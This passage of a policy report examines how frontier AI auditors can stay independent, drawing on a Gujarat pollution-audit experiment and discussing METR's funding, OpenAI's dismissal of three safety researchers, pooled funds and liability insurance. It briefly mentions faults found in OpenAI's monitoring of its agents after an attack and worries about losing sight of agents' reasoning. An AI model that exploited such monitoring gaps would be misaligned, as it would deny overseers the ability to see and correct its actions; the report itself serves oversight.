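Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in their study. Auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

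#### What the researchers changed

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system. They made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. The researchers had raised this money for the study.
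- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, typically about ten days later and without warning. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

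The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

#### Effects on the reports

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the law.

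The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Some false reporting continued. At plants under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

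#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

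The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern matches the regulator's penalties. The regulator issued a closure warning or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by more than ten times, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

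Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had an effect of their own. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. The study lasted only two years, and the auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges over a longer period.

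The results persuaded Gujarat's regulator to adopt random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

### Which remedies would work for frontier AI

Random assignment could work with as few as four assessors and six developers, because a lenient assessor would be no more likely than a strict one to get the next job. But assessors specialise, as SecureBio does in testing knowledge of biology and Apollo does in studying deception, so a lottery for one kind of test might have only one entrant. Learning how a developer works also takes time, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client. A fixed term of three years would let an assessor use what it had learned, provided the developer could not shorten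 or extend the term.

Flat pay from a central pool would be easy to copy. But Gujarat's experiment didn't test a pool financed by the audited companies, and six large contributors might have considerable influence over such a pool.

Back-checks would be easier in one respect, because a developer can save a copy of a model for a second team to test under the same conditions, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day. The second team couldn't repeat an interview in the same way, because the employee would already know the questions. A back-check rate of 20% would also be too low. At that rate, a Gujarati team with 15 plants could expect several back-checks a year. If six frontier developers each had one audit a year, there would be about one back-check a year across the whole industry, and an assessor with a single client might wait five years for one. A supervisor would therefore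 have to recheck part of every audit, probably with staff from a government institute so that competitors weren't checking one another.

Paying for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with the auditor's, and nobody has one for most questions about frontier AI. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A supervisor could have a developer train a hidden ability into a test model, or leave one server off a list, and pay a bonus to auditors who noticed. This would show only how well the auditors found the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

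The effect on pollution is the least likely to carry over to the United States, where no federal regulator has routine power to shut down an unsafe model. The European Commission has such a power, so honest audits might have more effect in the EU.

Duflo and colleagues think that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in markets with only a few large firms, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without a regulator. Credit rating is one such market.

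### Who pays AI assessors now

METR has moved furthest from the auditee-pays model. It accepted no payment from OpenAI for reviewing the Hugging Face attack, although it used OpenAI's computing credits. CNBC reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The new commitments should let METR refuse developers' money for some time, but it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

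Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to CNA. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum would be $200 million a year, almost 15 times METR's total contributions in 2024.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and justified this by the importance and urgency of the task. It also said that independent evaluation had no settled funding system and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

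Accenture is a large consultancy with many other clients, so losing Anthropic would hurt it less than it would hurt a small laboratory. But it has also invested at least $1 billion of its own money in a business that depends on developers inviting evaluators in. It would be useful to know what other work Accenture does for Anthropic, since side contracts were part of the problem at Enron. The two companies plan to work with other developers and evaluators, which could gradually make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic.

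Private investors are also interested in AI testing. Vals AI, which tests how models perform on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding.

None of this money gives an assessor the right to enter a developer's offices. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence also depends on what happens to an auditor after an unfavourable report. METR wouldn't lose a fee, but it could lose the access it needs to do its work. That concern influenced how METR and Redwood drafted the Hugging Face report. METR needed OpenAI's permission to look for faults in the company's monitoring, but it found and reported some that OpenAI had missed. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, therefore goes too far when it argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of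 AI companies at all.

### OpenAI's dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and both link their dismissal to their contact with outside assessors.

Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

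Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang gives a different account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), saying OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had previously needed the inbox for her work and says she couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

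OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said its investigation found a serious breach of trust that the researchers' public letter did not mention. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. METR declined to comment.

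Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence, though an employer may have legitimate reasons to keep such evidence private. The researchers could also have worked properly with METR in general but broken a rule on some occasion.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

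Contracts alone would not settle their other worry. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company might search their phones for messages to outsiders. An assessor may need an engineer to tell them about a log that no official document lists, and an engineer who doesn't know what they are allowed to share will probably say nothing. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Such rules would help regardless of whether OpenAI or the researchers are right about the dismissals.

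### Other ways to arrange and pay for audits

The main alternatives deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Does the developer still choose the auditor? | Can it withhold future work? | Does the remedy deal with side contracts and job moves? | Does it secure access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and cooling-off periods | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Assignment by a public body | No | No | Only with separate rules | Only if the law requires access |
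| Pooled fund that appoints assessors | No | Not directly | Only with separate rules | Only by agreement or law |
| Philanthropy | It decides whom to admit | It can refuse future access | Partly | No |
| Compulsory insurance | It chooses an insurer | It can change insurer | Partly | Yes, as a condition of cover |

#### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Rules on disclosure and waiting periods are cheap and quick to introduce. An auditor could publish its commercial ties to the developer, and its staff could wait before auditing a former employer, as California's AB 1405 will require in some cases. The strongest objection is that the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. If readers learn that an auditor earns half its income from one client, they have reason to doubt its report but still have no better one to use.

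Such rules may achieve little by themselves. Gujarat's old system limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and dishonest auditors risked losing their certificates, but 29% of the readings were still false. Long cooling-off periods would also keep some of the field's few hundred specialists from auditing the developers they understand best.

#### Assignment by a public body

Assignment has the best evidence, because it was central to the Gujarat experiment. It would also change most current plans. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically choose and pay the verification bodies under the FRONTIER Act and similar proposals. CNBC reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said he had told one of the act's sponsors that OpenAI supports the act's verification provision.

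The main danger is that officials would assign a weak or politically friendly auditor. Americans have some reason to fear this after the White House forced out CAISI's director within days. A public lottery among qualified assessors would make favouritism harder, although officials could still influence who qualified. Publishing the criteria, allowing appeals, and including members from outside the administration in the appointing body would help.

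#### A levy or pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. In 2025 they estimated each company's contribution at $10 million to $50 million a year, so six companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million. Even a $10 million contribution would exceed the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-3 audit to cost.

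The formula is flawed because a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending of its own. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis.

A more serious objection is that a voluntary fund would still depend on the industry as a whole. No single developer could punish its auditor by withholding a fee, but developers that disliked strict audits could reduce their contributions together. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but it would need legislation, and the government might spend the money on something else.

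The Gujarat results suggest that an auditor could be paid with developers' money and still be reasonably independent, provided that no developer could choose the auditor, change its fee or end its appointment. The experiment did not test this directly, because the pool that paid the auditors in Gujarat was funded from outside the industry.

#### Philanthropy

Donations let METR work without fees from the companies it assesses, and they can also pay for investigations that no developer would commission. But donors can withdraw as freely as clients, and Koivula and Tlaie considered philanthropic money too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR's $71 million makes the objection about size less convincing than it was in 2025, at least for METR, the best-known assessor.

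Funding from donors can also bias an auditor. A non-profit whose donors fear AI may have reasons to emphasize bad news, and some Trump administration officials distrusted assessors because of their links to effective altruism. Publishing the methods and evidence partly addresses bias in either direction, but the developer can redact the evidence.

#### Compulsory liability insurance

AI Frontiers proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would then assess each developer to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. If the assessment was too lenient, the insurer would lose its own money when claims came in.

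An auditor paid by the developer may lose a client by reporting that a risk is higher than believed, whereas an insurer has a good financial reason to want that information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insurer covers up to $1 billion of damage and believes there is a 1% chance each year of a claim that large. It sets its price expecting to pay an average of $10 million a year in claims. If the true chance is 3%, it will pay an average of $30 million, so an audit that revealed the mistake would be worth $20 million a year to the insurer.

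The insurer could also demand access as a condition of cover. If developers could not legally operate without cover, they would have to give some insurer access. A developer might look for a more lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own capital.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives examples of insurers that helped make dangerous technologies safer. Fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick, and car insurers paid for crash ratings. Nuclear insurers estimated in the 1970s that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells voluntary AI insurance, though he completed the underlying research before joining.

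Trout also describes a serious weakness in liability insurance. An insurer pays when its client is legally responsible, so it may gain more from hiding evidence than from preventing harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because written findings could help prove negligence. An AI insurer might likewise commission an honest audit and then keep it secret. Trout wants laws that require companies to disclose incidents and make clear who is liable. He also favours no-fault liability for certain catastrophes, which would make the developer pay without proof of negligence.

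### Losses larger than an insurer's capital

Insurance gives the weakest protection against the disasters that matter most in frontier audits. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion to pay claims, and a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The public's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the insurer's is only $5 million because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion.

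A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would save the public an expected $50 million but the insurer only $2.5 million. The insurer therefore wouldn't pay for it, and would gain little by insisting that the developer did. A second safeguard that halved the damage, to $50 billion, would save the insurer nothing, because damage of either size would bankrupt it. The insurer would also have little reason to pay for an audit that might show either safeguard was needed.

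Losses on this scale are plausible. Trout cites estimates that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion. An insurer also can't rely on spreading the risk among many customers, because one flaw in a widely used model could harm all of them at once.

Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. After losing $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, they quickly restricted terrorism insurance or stopped selling it, and the US government had to step in. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance for much smaller risks. A law requiring cover for every possible loss could therefore amount to a ban on frontier AI. If the law instead capped the required cover at an amount insurers could afford, victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap, since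 a catastrophe could also bankrupt the developer.

A large developer could insure itself through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. This would satisfy a badly written law without producing an independent assessment, because the developer would control the insurer.

Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers own together. Each member would have a reason to watch the others, and no single company would control the board. The nuclear industry has one such insurer, along with a joint pool run by commercial insurers. But a mutual would still have limited capital. If six developers each put in $5 billion, the fund would hold $30 billion. Halving the chance of the $100 billion disaster would then be worth $15 million a year to the mutual, still less than the safeguard's cost of $20 million. The fund would cover less than 0.2% of a loss as large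 as the pandemic's.

Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for rare catastrophes, but argues that insurers would study them carefully because they couldn't spread the cost. The nuclear estimate supports his argument in the case of accidents that insurers could pay for. The state would probably have to cover losses beyond that, as it did with terrorism, and would then have its own financial reason to send in assessors whom the developer had not chosen.
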